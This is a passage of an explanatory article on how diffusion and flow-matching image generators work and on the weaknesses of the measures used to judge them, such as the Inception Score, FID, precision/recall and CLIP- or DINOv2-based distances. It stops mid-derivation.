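# Diffusion image models and the difficulty of defining a good image or a faithful one

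## How diffusion models make images, and what there is to judge

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known generators, including the Stable Diffusion series, are diffusion models. These are neural networks trained to remove noise from images, and they make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

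It is hard to say whether any one of those pictures is good, because a picture can look like a real photograph without showing what was requested, or match the request exactly and still look dreadful. Researchers use "quality" to mean several different properties, and the way a diffusion model works doesn't determine which one is right.

### Training and sampling

Most later work builds on the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training starts with a real image $x_0$, stored as a list of pixel values. The training program picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and 1,000, draws a random number $\epsilon$ from a bell curve for every pixel value, and mixes image and noise:

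$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so $x_1$ is a nearly untouched image and $x_{1000}$ is practically all noise. The network receives the mixture and the step number, and outputs a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ at the noise that went in. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

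$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2$$

That is the whole objective. It has no term for beauty or for whether an image makes sense.

To make a new image, the sampler begins with pure noise $x_{1000}$ and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, the sampler subtracts a small part of it, and then adds a little fresh noise $z$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

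Here $\alpha_t$ is the ratio of $\bar\alpha_t$ to $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much noise goes back in (none at the last step).

Diffusion models remove noise in small steps so that the picture can settle gradually on one of many possible images, layout first and texture later. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, so a single step would be enough in principle. But a very noisy input is compatible with many clean images, and a network that minimises squared error does best by predicting their average. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this as the reason why sampling in only a few steps produces blurry pictures. Current samplers use far fewer than 1,000 steps, often around 50, and some researchers train a second network to imitate the long process in a handful of steps.

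### Steering with a prompt

To make a model that takes prompts, developers train it on captioned images and give the network the caption $c$ along with the noisy image, so the predicted noise depends on both. Users nearly always want the caption to influence the image more strongly than this, and the usual method is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022).

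The method needs one small change in training. Some of the time the program throws the caption away and puts a blank in its place; for text prompts, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes, the blank can be an empty string, written $\varnothing$. The same network thereby learns to denoise with and without a caption. (Ho and Salimans, who worked with category labels, found that blanking 10 or 20 per cent of them served about equally well, and 50 per cent worse.) At every sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

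$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the formula returns the ordinary captioned prediction, and above 1 the result is further from the uncaptioned prediction than the captioned prediction is. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with $w = s - 1$, which often confuses comparisons of settings between papers. Common values of $s$ for Stable Diffusion models are around 5.

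If both predictions were exact, the difference in the brackets would show how to change the image to make an ideal classifier more certain that this caption, and no other, belonged to it. A high scale therefore favours unmistakable examples of what the caption names, and these tend to resemble one another.

Ho and Salimans measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. As they raised the scale, the samples grew less varied, each image became more convincing, and the strongly guided ones took on saturated colours. FID, which measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, fell from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at $w = 0.3$, then climbed to 21.53 at $w = 4$. Lower is better. The Inception Score, an older measure that rewards images a classifier can label with confidence, rose throughout, from 82 to 421. Over most of the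 range, then, raising the scale improves one standard measure of quality and worsens the other. The pattern is similar with text prompts. *Guidance Matters* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate guidance methods, describes a high scale as tightening the match to the prompt while causing oversaturation and visible artifacts.

### Close relatives and undisclosed designs

Flow-matching models are closely related to diffusion models. They mix image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the direction of travel, $\epsilon - x_0$, instead of the noise. The loss is again a squared error, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) writes the two losses side by side. *Beyond Trajectory Matching* (2026) derives formulas for converting between the ideal predictions of the noise, the clean image and the direction, so that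 any one of them gives the other two. The methods therefore differ in how they weight the noise levels and in what the network outputs. *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) also treats flow matching as a reformulation of diffusion, and rejects the common idea that its straight lines make it a simpler kind of model. FLUX.1, a widely used family of generators from the company Black Forest Labs, was trained with flow matching, which the news article *Out of the Black Forest* calls "a form of diffusion".

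Autoregressive generators instead build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as a language model writes text. PixelCNN, an early example, generated images one pixel at a time.

Outsiders often cannot tell which method a leading commercial system uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that OpenAI declined to specify whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a hybrid. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for the successor, covers training data and content filters but not architecture. The method matters little for judging finished pictures, since the usual measures can be computed from the pictures alone, but it matters more for adjusting a generator to score better, because many techniques for doing so operate directly on the sampling steps.

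### Networks that turn images into numbers

Automatic measures of image quality rarely compare pixels directly, because pixel distance can be large between images that look almost the same. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, shifted small photographs by a pixel or two and searched the original collection for the closest match by pixel distance. A shift of two pixels hardly changes how a picture looks, but it was enough to make a different photograph the closest match.

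An encoder offers a better basis for comparison. It is a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. These lists are points in a feature space, where images with similar content should ideally be near each other. The most widely used encoder in this field is Inception, which was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. FID compares images in Inception's feature space. The features an encoder picks up depend on what it was trained to do. In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, a survey of ways to evaluate image generators, Borji (2021) warns that Inception features favour ImageNet-like pictures and can mislead on other material.

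CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on captioned images from the web to place each image close to its own caption in a shared feature space and far from mismatched captions. The closeness of an image to a prompt can then be measured as a single number. This makes CLIP the easiest automatic way to check whether an image fits its prompt, but the number doesn't show which part of the image is wrong.

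Vision-language models, or VLMs, join an image encoder to a language model. They take a picture and a written question and write an answer, which can be wrong. A researcher can ask how many bicycles are in the picture, and then separately what colour they are.

### Why the training loss does not settle quality

Training lowers a model's loss, and perhaps the model with the lowest loss makes the best pictures. If so, we could skip all these evaluation methods.

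The loss is closely tied to likelihood, which is how probable a model makes real images that it did not train on. With the right weights on the different noise levels, the squared errors add up to an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so lowering them raises a guaranteed minimum for the likelihood. Likelihood is a reasonable thing to maximise, because a model that matched the true distribution of images exactly would have the best possible likelihood and would also produce perfect samples. However, no real model matches the distribution exactly, and among inexact models a better likelihood does not guarantee better samples.

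Theis and colleagues give a construction, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, that makes the gap plain. Take an excellent model $p$ and a hopeless one $q$ that produces only white noise. Now build a third model that uses $p$ one time in a hundred and $q$ the other ninety-nine. For any real image $x$,

$$\log\,[\,0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\,] \;\ge\; \log\,[\,0.01\,p(x)\,] \;=\; \log p(x) - \log 100$$

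A model can have an excellent likelihood and still produce garbage 99 times in 100. If a mixture draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and produces garbage otherwise, its log-likelihood for an image is at most $\log 100$, or about 4.61 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), below the excellent model's. This penalty stays the same however large the image, while log-likelihoods grow with the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs, models can differ by thousands of nats. Spread over the 3,072 values in each image, 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per value, which is lost when published results are rounded.

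Good samples don't guarantee a high likelihood either. A lookup table that stores training images and returns them with imperceptible noise produces excellent samples, yet it assigns almost no probability to any image it has not stored. If the lookup table replaces the white noise in the mixture, the samples look real at least 99 per cent of the time, and the log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats below that of the mixture's other component.

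This argument shows what is possible, but nobody trains a model that picks at random between a good model and static. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which models with better likelihoods did fool human observers more often, although it used small image patches and tested only models trained for likelihood. They also point out that the mixture would still be useful for filling in the missing part of a real photograph. It would behave almost exactly like the good model, because the visible part is much more probable under $p$ than under $q$. Likelihood therefore measures something real about a model, but not how its samples look.

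Diffusion models show the same gap without a contrived example. Ho and colleagues trained one version on the full likelihood bound and another on the plain squared error given above, which puts less weight on the steps with very little noise. On CIFAR-10, the first had a slightly better likelihood, 3.70 bits per pixel value against 3.75 (lower is better), but a much worse FID, 13.51 against 3.17. Their explanation is that most of the information a model needs to make an exact copy of an image describes details that nobody can see.

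Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, compared two stronger models on the same collection. The one built for appearance had an FID of 2.02 and a likelihood of 3.21 bits, while the one built for likelihood had an FID of 9.37 and a likelihood of 2.64 bits. They then used the first model for the noisy early part of sampling and the second for the rest, which gave an FID of 2.14 and a likelihood of 2.62 bits. The images were tiny, and FID is a flawed measure of appearance. Even so, the result is evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between likelihood and appearance. The two depend on different stages of denoising, and a model can do well at one stage and poorly at another.

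A variation is to score a single generated picture by the probability the model assigns to it, but this can favour plain pictures. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the most probable images of several diffusion models and found blank pictures, cartoon-like drawings and blurs, although the models' training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. On a collection of face photographs, the likelihood estimates had a 97 per cent correlation with the amount of information in the image, so they largely measured how plain it was.

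Guidance further loosens the connection between training and output, because at a scale above 1 the sampler no longer draws from the distribution that training fitted. Users still raise the scale because they prefer the resulting images.

### Four questions about one prompt

Suppose someone types "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". There are at least four things to ask about what comes back.

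Realism is how hard it would be to tell a single image from a photograph. Distributional resemblance is how closely a set of generated images matches a set of real ones in content and variety, so a single image cannot have it. Prompt faithfulness is how far an image shows what the words ask for, which here means two counts, two kinds of object, a colour, a material and a position. Whether an image that gets six of those seven right is nearly faithful or simply wrong depends on how faithfulness is defined. Whether people like an image can be measured in two ways. Viewers can rate how good it looks without seeing the prompt (aesthetic quality), or choose between two candidates with the prompt in view (human preference). Networks trained to predict such choices, known as reward models, are now often used to judge images.

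A picture can pass one test and fail another. A crisp, perfectly lit image of three white bicycles parked behind two live Friesians could pass for a holiday snapshot, even though it gets both of the prompt's counts, the material and the position wrong. A felt-tip drawing may have every item in place, but no one would mistake it for a photograph. A generator might return the same excellent picture every time anyone types the prompt. Each copy would look real, show the right things and please its viewer, but the set would lack the variety of real photographs.

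The opposite failure, realistic images that don't match their prompts, is less obvious. If someone shuffles the captions of a thousand accurately captioned real photographs, nearly every photograph will have the wrong caption. But a measure that only compares sets of images will give the same result as before, because the photographs haven't changed.

People also don't always like the most believable image best. *Guidance Matters* notes that people often favour vivid colours, which a high guidance scale produces, so they may well prefer a lurid version of the bicycles under an orange sky to a plainer, more believable one.

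The plastic cows have to look like plastic for the image to be faithful. A rater who is asked only "do these cows look real?" will mark down the picture that followed the prompt and reward the one with live animals. Comparing the image with real photographs will not help much either, since few people have photographed this scene.

The field's vocabulary makes these questions easier to confuse, especially the word "fidelity". Borji defines it as how realistic a generated image is, and contrasts it with diversity. Ho and Salimans use it in the same way when they write that guidance increases sample fidelity but reduces variety. In work on text-to-image models, the word can also mean closeness to the prompt, which others call "alignment" or "consistency". Guidance itself is described in both ways. Ho and Salimans describe the gain as realism, while the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes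 it as better alignment with the guiding information. A claim that a method "improves fidelity" could therefore mean either, and the felt-tip drawing would score high on closeness to the prompt but near zero on realism.

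## Resemblance to a set of real images

One statistical definition of a good generator is that it draws images from the same distribution as real ones. Among photographs of faces, for example, some ages, poses and kinds of lighting are common and others rare, and the generator should match those frequencies. If $P_r$ is the distribution of real images and $P_g$ that of the generated ones, the ideal is $P_g = P_r$, and the generator is worse the further apart they are.

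A single image can't show that distance, because variety is a property of the set. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. GANs (generative adversarial networks) are an older family of generators in which one network makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. A discriminator that examines images one by one does not penalize the generator for making them alike, so all the outputs can converge on whichever image the discriminator currently rates as most realistic. To prevent this, they let the discriminator compare each image with the rest of its batch. Measures of distributional resemblance need many images for the same reason.

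### The Inception Score

The same paper introduced the Inception Score, which Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, call the most widely used measure of image generators at the time. For each generated image $x$, the Inception classifier outputs probabilities $p(y|x)$ over the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Averaging these over all the generated images gives $p(y)$, and the score is

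$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. The score is high when the classifier is sure what each image shows and the images are spread over many categories. It runs from 1 to 1,000. Salimans and colleagues found that it correlated well with human judgments.

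The Inception Score formula doesn't use real images. A generator that made only one picture per category would get the maximum score of 1,000 if the classifier labeled each picture with certainty. Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels and adjusted them to raise the classifier's confidence in one category after another. The results looked nothing like natural images but scored 986, while real ImageNet photographs scored about 64.

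### FID step by step

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to bring real images into the comparison. The calculation uses the same Inception network, but takes the 2,048 features from its last pooling layer instead of the category probabilities. For the real images, it finds the average of each feature (the mean vector $m_r$) and a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together (the covariance matrix $C_r$). It then does the same for the generated images, usually 50,000 of them, to get $m_g$ and $C_g$. Finally it treats each set of features as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that its mean and covariance describe completely, and takes the Fréchet distance between the two clouds:

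$$\text{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}$ stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the square of the distance, but researchers generally report this value as the FID.

If images had only one feature, the formula would reduce to $(m_r - m_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The distance is $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$. The difference in means contributes 0.25, and the generated images' lower variety contributes 0.04.

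To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. The damage was crude, and FID can depart from people's judgments of the subtler differences between modern generators.

### What the mean and covariance leave out

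FID does not show the direction of an error. In the one-feature example, a generator with a standard deviation of 1.2 would also score 0.29, but its images would vary too much rather than too little. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows that this matters for guidance in diffusion models, because images are more scattered than real ones at a low guidance scale and less varied at a high one. Chen's alternative measure reports the direction separately.

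Two different sets can also have an FID of zero. Suppose the real feature is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal chance, while the generated feature is 0 with chance 3/4 and $-2$ or $+2$ with chance 1/8 each. Both have mean 0. The real variance is 1, and the generated variance is $\tfrac18 \cdot 4 + \tfrac18 \cdot 4 = 1$. The FID is therefore zero, even though the sets share no values. Kernel Inception Distance, a popular alternative to FID, also fails to distinguish them, because in its usual form it compares averages of powers only up to the third, and these sets first differ at the fourth.

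Chen proves that every distribution with any variation has such a counterpart. Chen also adjusted 512 small images, starting from noise, until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference set. The real photographs scored so badly mainly because 512 is a very small sample. No ordinary generator would produce such images by accident. The result is more worrying for anyone who trains a generator to lower its FID, since training could lower the score in the same way without making the images look more real.

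### Precision and recall

A single number also can't separate poor images from missing variety. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, compared two generators of handwritten digits with FIDs of 32 and 29. One made realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other made poor digits that seemed to cover them all. They proposed two numbers instead, and began by splitting both distributions into a shared part $\mu$ and a remainder:

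$$P_g = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_g, \qquad P_r = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_r$$

Precision, $\alpha$, is the share of the generator's output that belongs to the common part, $\mu$, and recall, $\beta$, is the share of the real distribution that belongs to it. Many choices of $\mu$ are possible, so this method gives a curve of precision and recall pairs.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, simplified the question to whether each image falls within the range of the other set. They computed features for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, then drew a ball around each real image that just reached its third-nearest real neighbour. Together the balls approximate the region that real images occupy. Precision is the fraction of generated images inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the fraction of real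 images inside at least one ball when the balls are drawn around generated images instead.

They tried this on four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that makes faces. One version made good images with moderate variety. Another had more variety, but nearly all its faces were broken. The two had about the same FID, but the second had much lower precision.

The one-feature examples show how the two approaches complement each other. When FID is zero, no generated value falls among the real ones, so precision and recall are both zero. When FID is 0.29, both bell curves stretch along the whole line, so precision and recall are both a perfect 1 by the exact definition, which does not depend on how often each value occurs. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) states this definition in terms of the range each distribution can reach.

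This is a serious weakness for recall. A generator that makes the same face 99 times in 100 and otherwise draws from the full range of faces has perfect recall by that definition. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When they replaced a random part of StyleGAN's output with its average face, measured recall went up slightly because the balls around the remaining images had grown to fill the gaps. *CADMA* (2026) criticizes geometric recall more generally, because it can be high for a generator that covers the real distribution badly.

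Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that all current measures of this type are flawed. They ran six pairs of measures through 14 simple checks on artificial data, and every measure failed many of them. In one check, the real and generated points lie on the surfaces of two spheres of different sizes, so nothing overlaps and every score should be low. In high dimensions, many measures give low scores only when the generated sphere is larger, or only when it is smaller. The checks are strict, and some concern spreadsheet data rather than pictures. Still, it is safer to use precision to compare two generators than to read a score of 0.8 as meaning that 80 per cent of the images are realistic.

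### Three hard cases

Even a perfect measure of distributional resemblance would give some generators odd scores. For example, a lookup table that returns stored training images has an FID of zero, apart from sampling error, if the training set is also the reference set. Real photographs from outside that set score worse. In *AdvFD* (2026), the ImageNet validation photographs score 1.68 against the reference images. Barratt and Sharma warn that a generator can score well on most measures of this kind by memorising its training images.

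Using held-out photographs as the reference would remove the copier's unfair advantage, but the copier would still score well because its training images are themselves a fair sample of real photographs. It meets the definition even though its images aren't new, so Barratt and Sharma want researchers to report a separate check for copying.

A generator that makes the same perfect picture every time rightly fails by this definition. Its images have no variation, so even if the picture matches the real average in the one-feature example, the distance is $0 + (1-0)^2 = 1$, more than three times that of the imperfect generator above. The single-picture generator also gets the minimum Inception Score, which is 1. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues came close to this case with truncation, a setting that pulls a GAN's random inputs towards their average. At full truncation, precision was high and recall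 was zero.

But a person who wants one picture may not care how closely a model's images, as a group, resemble a set of real ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues remark that researchers who claimed to optimise FID almost always showed images from a truncated version of their model, which had less variety and often a worse FID. When people look at pictures one at a time, they are willing to give up some variety for better pictures.

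The definition works worst for scenes that no photograph shows, such as the four white bicycles and three plastic cows. A measure of this kind penalizes images unlike the reference set, even real photographs. FID rose each time Heusel and colleagues replaced more of their celebrity portraits with ImageNet photographs, from a quarter to half to three-quarters. Sajjadi and colleagues used photographs from five CIFAR-10 categories as the reference, and precision fell when they added real photographs from the other five to the set being scored. A perfect picture of the plastic cows would probably count against a generator in the same way.

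Scoring images individually doesn't solve this. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues extended precision to a realism score for single images. The score compares the image's distance from each real photograph with the size of that photograph's ball, and keeps the best result. Unusual photographs have few close neighbours and therefore large balls, so a strange image that lands in one can get a very inaccurate score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues discarded the larger half of the balls, which made the scores more consistent but also removed the rare photographs that an unusual scene is most likely to resemble.

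### How many images are enough

FID is a distance between two distributions, but researchers can only estimate it from a sample. The estimate is too high on average, even for a perfect generator, because the sample's mean and covariance always differ slightly from the true values and the formula counts a difference in either direction as distance.

With one feature of standard deviation 1, a perfect generator's expected score is about $1.5/n$ for $n$ images, which is negligible. This bias can be much larger with many features, because the covariance matrix has an entry for every pair. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that it can grow as $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features. For independent features of standard deviation 1, their expansion gives a bias of roughly $d(d+5)/4n$, or 21 for 2,048 features and 50,000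 images. Real Inception features vary less and are strongly correlated, so the bias in practice is much smaller, though not negligible.

An earlier correction, FID∞, relies on most of the bias shrinking in proportion to $1/n$. In its simplest form, it splits $N$ images into groups of $N/3$ and $2N/3$, computes FID for each, and subtracts the smaller group's score from twice the larger group's. If the bias is $a/n$, both terms contain a bias of $3a/N$, which the subtraction removes. Chen and colleagues extend this with VALE, which also cancels the smaller terms in $1/n^2$ and beyond, and gives less weight to noisier estimates.

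Their other method, RTD, uses some of the images to make a rough estimate of the covariance, then writes the remaining error as a series of terms and estimates each term from separate batches of images. Using separate batches removes the bias because the product of two independent batches' random errors is zero on average, whereas the square of one batch's error is always positive.

They prove that the number of images needed for a fixed accuracy grows as $d^2$ for ordinary FID, as $d^{3/2}$ for FID∞ and only as $d$ for RTD, and that no method can improve on this last rate. The proofs assume that the features are exactly Gaussian and that the real images' statistics are known. To see whether the gains survive in practice, they tested seven ImageNet generators, with these average errors in FID:

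| Method | 10,000 images | 20,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | 3.588 | 1.724 | 0.629 |
| FID∞ | 0.211 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| VALE (second order) | 0.137 | 0.107 | 0.105 |
| RTD | 101.592 | 0.490 | 0.079 |

RTD is the most accurate method at the usual 50,000 images but is useless at 10,000, where VALE is as accurate as FID∞ is at 50,000. Nobody knows the true FIDs, so Chen and colleagues measured the errors against RTD's own estimates from 300,000 images. This might favour RTD, but it was also the most accurate at 50,000 images when they used FID∞ or ordinary FID to set the target.

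An error of 0.63 is large next to the 1.68 that real validation photographs score, perhaps a third of which is itself sampling bias. Rankings are more reliable than the scores, though the bias can differ between generators, and *HistoFID* (2026), a study of medical images, warns that this can reorder them for reasons unrelated to image quality. For the seven ImageNet generators, the error of ordinary FID was nearly the same, with a standard deviation of only 0.027, so comparisons between them at the same sample size would mostly hold unless the scores were very close. Comparing a score from 10,000 images with one from 50,000 would be much less reliable.

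A more accurate FID still depends only on means and covariances. *MIND* (2026) replaces the Gaussian formula as well. It projects the features onto many lines and measures how far the values on each line must move to turn one set into the other. Its scores on 5,000 images correlate highly with FID scores on 50,000. In the example where FID is zero, every value would have to move by 1, so this kind of distance would be 1.

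## Whether a lower FID means better images

If one generator had a lower FID than another and sampling error were not a problem, most researchers would conclude that it makes better images. This conclusion assumes that Inception's features capture what people notice in a picture, that the mean and covariance of those features describe a set of images well enough, and that the generator's images ought to resemble the reference photographs. Any of these assumptions can fail on its own, and researchers have tested each one. More recently, they have also trained generators to lower FID directly, which shows how far the score can fall while people still see flaws in the images.

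### What Inception's features respond to

Inception's last layer computes the score for each ImageNet category as a single weighted sum of the 2,048 features that FID uses. Because this step is so simple, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues suspected in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that the features record little more than which ImageNet objects a picture seems to contain.

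They first looked for the parts of a picture that affect FID most. A single picture has no FID, so they took the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and calculated how sensitive FID was to Inception's response to each area of it. In portraits from StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, the sensitive areas were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception classifies a portrait by whatever else is there, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard, and FID was most sensitive to those objects. ImageNet does have categories for cats, and in cat pictures the sensitive areas were more often on the cat.

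If FID depends on seat belts, a set of portraits could score better simply by containing the right number of seat belts. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this without changing the generator. They counted how many real portraits Inception assigned to each category, then selected generated portraits to match those counts. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70. The same procedure lowered it by 8 to 11 per cent on five collections of images.

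They then targeted all the features at once. They generated 250,000 images, gave each one a weight, adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible, and sampled 50,000 of the images using the weights as probabilities. As a check, they computed the same Fréchet distance from CLIP's features, because CLIP learned from captions rather than ImageNet categories.

| Images | FID before | FID after | CLIP distance before | CLIP distance after |
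|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | 8.94 | 7.98 |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | 7.75 | 7.33 |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | 16.35 | 14.54 |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.04 |

FID fell by 42 to 72 per cent and the CLIP distance by 4 to 11 per cent. If a new generator had cut FID by 60 per cent, its images would have been obviously better. Here the faces with the largest weights and those with the smallest included realistic and visibly broken ones in roughly equal proportions. The small drop in the CLIP distance may reflect some real gain, perhaps in the mix of images, but that gain can't account for most of the fall in FID.

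A generator can also get such an advantage by accident. Projected FastGAN's discriminator uses a network trained on ImageNet, so training can lead the generator to reproduce the right mix of ImageNet objects. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at about the same FID and the same recall, and found many more distortions in Projected FastGAN's faces. StyleGAN2 scored clearly better on the CLIP distance, in line with an earlier study in which people compared the two.

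### Realism judged by a thousand people

These experiments show that FID can mislead, but not how often it does so among ordinary generators. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected the human judgments needed to find out. They tested 41 generators, each trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, photographs of bedrooms, or FFHQ (photographs of faces). More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. For each response, a participant saw one image, either from a generator or from its training set, and decided whether it was real. The researchers rated a generator as more realistic when participants were wrong more often.

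Images from diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than those from any other type of model on three of the four collections. On FFHQ, diffusion models tied with GANs and with generators built on transformers, the network design behind language models. Yet GANs often had a lower FID than diffusion models. Except on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, no common measure computed from Inception's features correlated strongly with the human results.

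One possible explanation is that the diffusion models' images are realistic but repetitive, which FID rightly penalises. To check this, Stein and colleagues measured the variety within each ImageNet category. GigaGAN was much further from the variety of real photographs than most diffusion models were, yet it had a better FID than they did. Another possibility was that people mistake unusual photographs for fakes, which would count unfairly against varied generators. About 13 people had judged each real image, and they mistook unusual images for fakes no more often than ordinary ones.

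Stein and colleagues therefore blamed the encoder and recommended keeping the formula but replacing Inception with DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of images without category labels. With DINOv2's features, the Fréchet distance matched human judgments far better, including on ImageNet. Large versions of CLIP and of MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, also did well. A newer classifier trained on more photographs and more categories had much the same faults as Inception, so the problem seems to come from training on classification rather than from Inception's age.

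The DINOv2 distance is also biased, though less so. A diffusion model with strong guidance scored very well on it despite making images that looked much alike within each category. All 41 generators date from 2023 or earlier, and each was trained on a single dataset, so DINOv2 may not work as well for current text-to-image systems. Some later results suggest that it doesn't.

### Whether the mean and covariance are enough

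Two very different sets of images can have the same mean and covariance, so the second assumption is false in general. It also requires the features to follow a Gaussian distribution, but Inception's features for standard image collections fail statistical tests for this. Lee and Kim (2026) note this in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* and credit the finding to Jayasumana and colleagues, who proposed a replacement for FID called CMMD in *Rethinking FID* (2024).

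CMMD changes both the encoder and the distance. It uses CLIP's features and compares the two sets through the similarity of individual pairs, as Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*. If $x$ and $x'$ are two real images' features, and $y$ and $y'$ two generated images' features, the squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y), \qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

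The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, with $\sigma$ controlling how quickly it falls. If the two sets have the same distribution, a pair with one member from each set is as similar on average as a pair from the same set, so the terms cancel.

In the earlier example with an FID of zero, the real feature was $-1$ or $+1$, and the generated one was usually 0 and sometimes $-2$ or $+2$. With $\sigma = 1$, two real images have an average similarity of 0.57, two generated images 0.64, and a real and a generated image 0.53. The result is $0.57 + 0.64 - 1.06 = 0.15$, so this distance distinguishes the two sets, which FID cannot do.

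For ordinary generators, the choice of distance seems to matter much less than the choice of encoder. Whichever encoder Stein and colleagues used, the Fréchet distance ranked the generators almost identically to a kernel distance, which compares images in pairs, as CMMD does. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reweighted their images to lower FID, Kernel Inception Distance fell just as sharply, although they hadn't tried to lower it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the usual kernel distance ignores some of the same differences as FID. Still, nobody has shown that FID ranked GANs above more realistic diffusion models because it treats features as Gaussian, whereas changing the encoder largely corrected the ranking. If CMMD agrees with people better than FID does on some test, CLIP's features may be the reason.

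### When the reference photographs are cluttered

Even with a perfect encoder and a perfect distance, FID is useful only if the reference images are worth imitating. Researchers often compare text-to-image generators with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. Lee and Kim point out that raising the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.5, or using more sampling steps, worsens its FID against COCO but improves its score from ImageReward, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. More steps make the sampling calculation more accurate, so we wouldn't expect them to make the pictures worse.

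To find the cause, Lee and Kim split FID into parts. FID is the smallest average squared distance that points in the real Gaussian cloud must travel to turn it into the generated one. Any such journey can be divided by direction, just as a walk of 3 miles north and 4 miles east covers a squared distance of $9 + 16 = 25$. If $T(x)$ is the place where a point $x$ ends up, the share of a direction $w$ is

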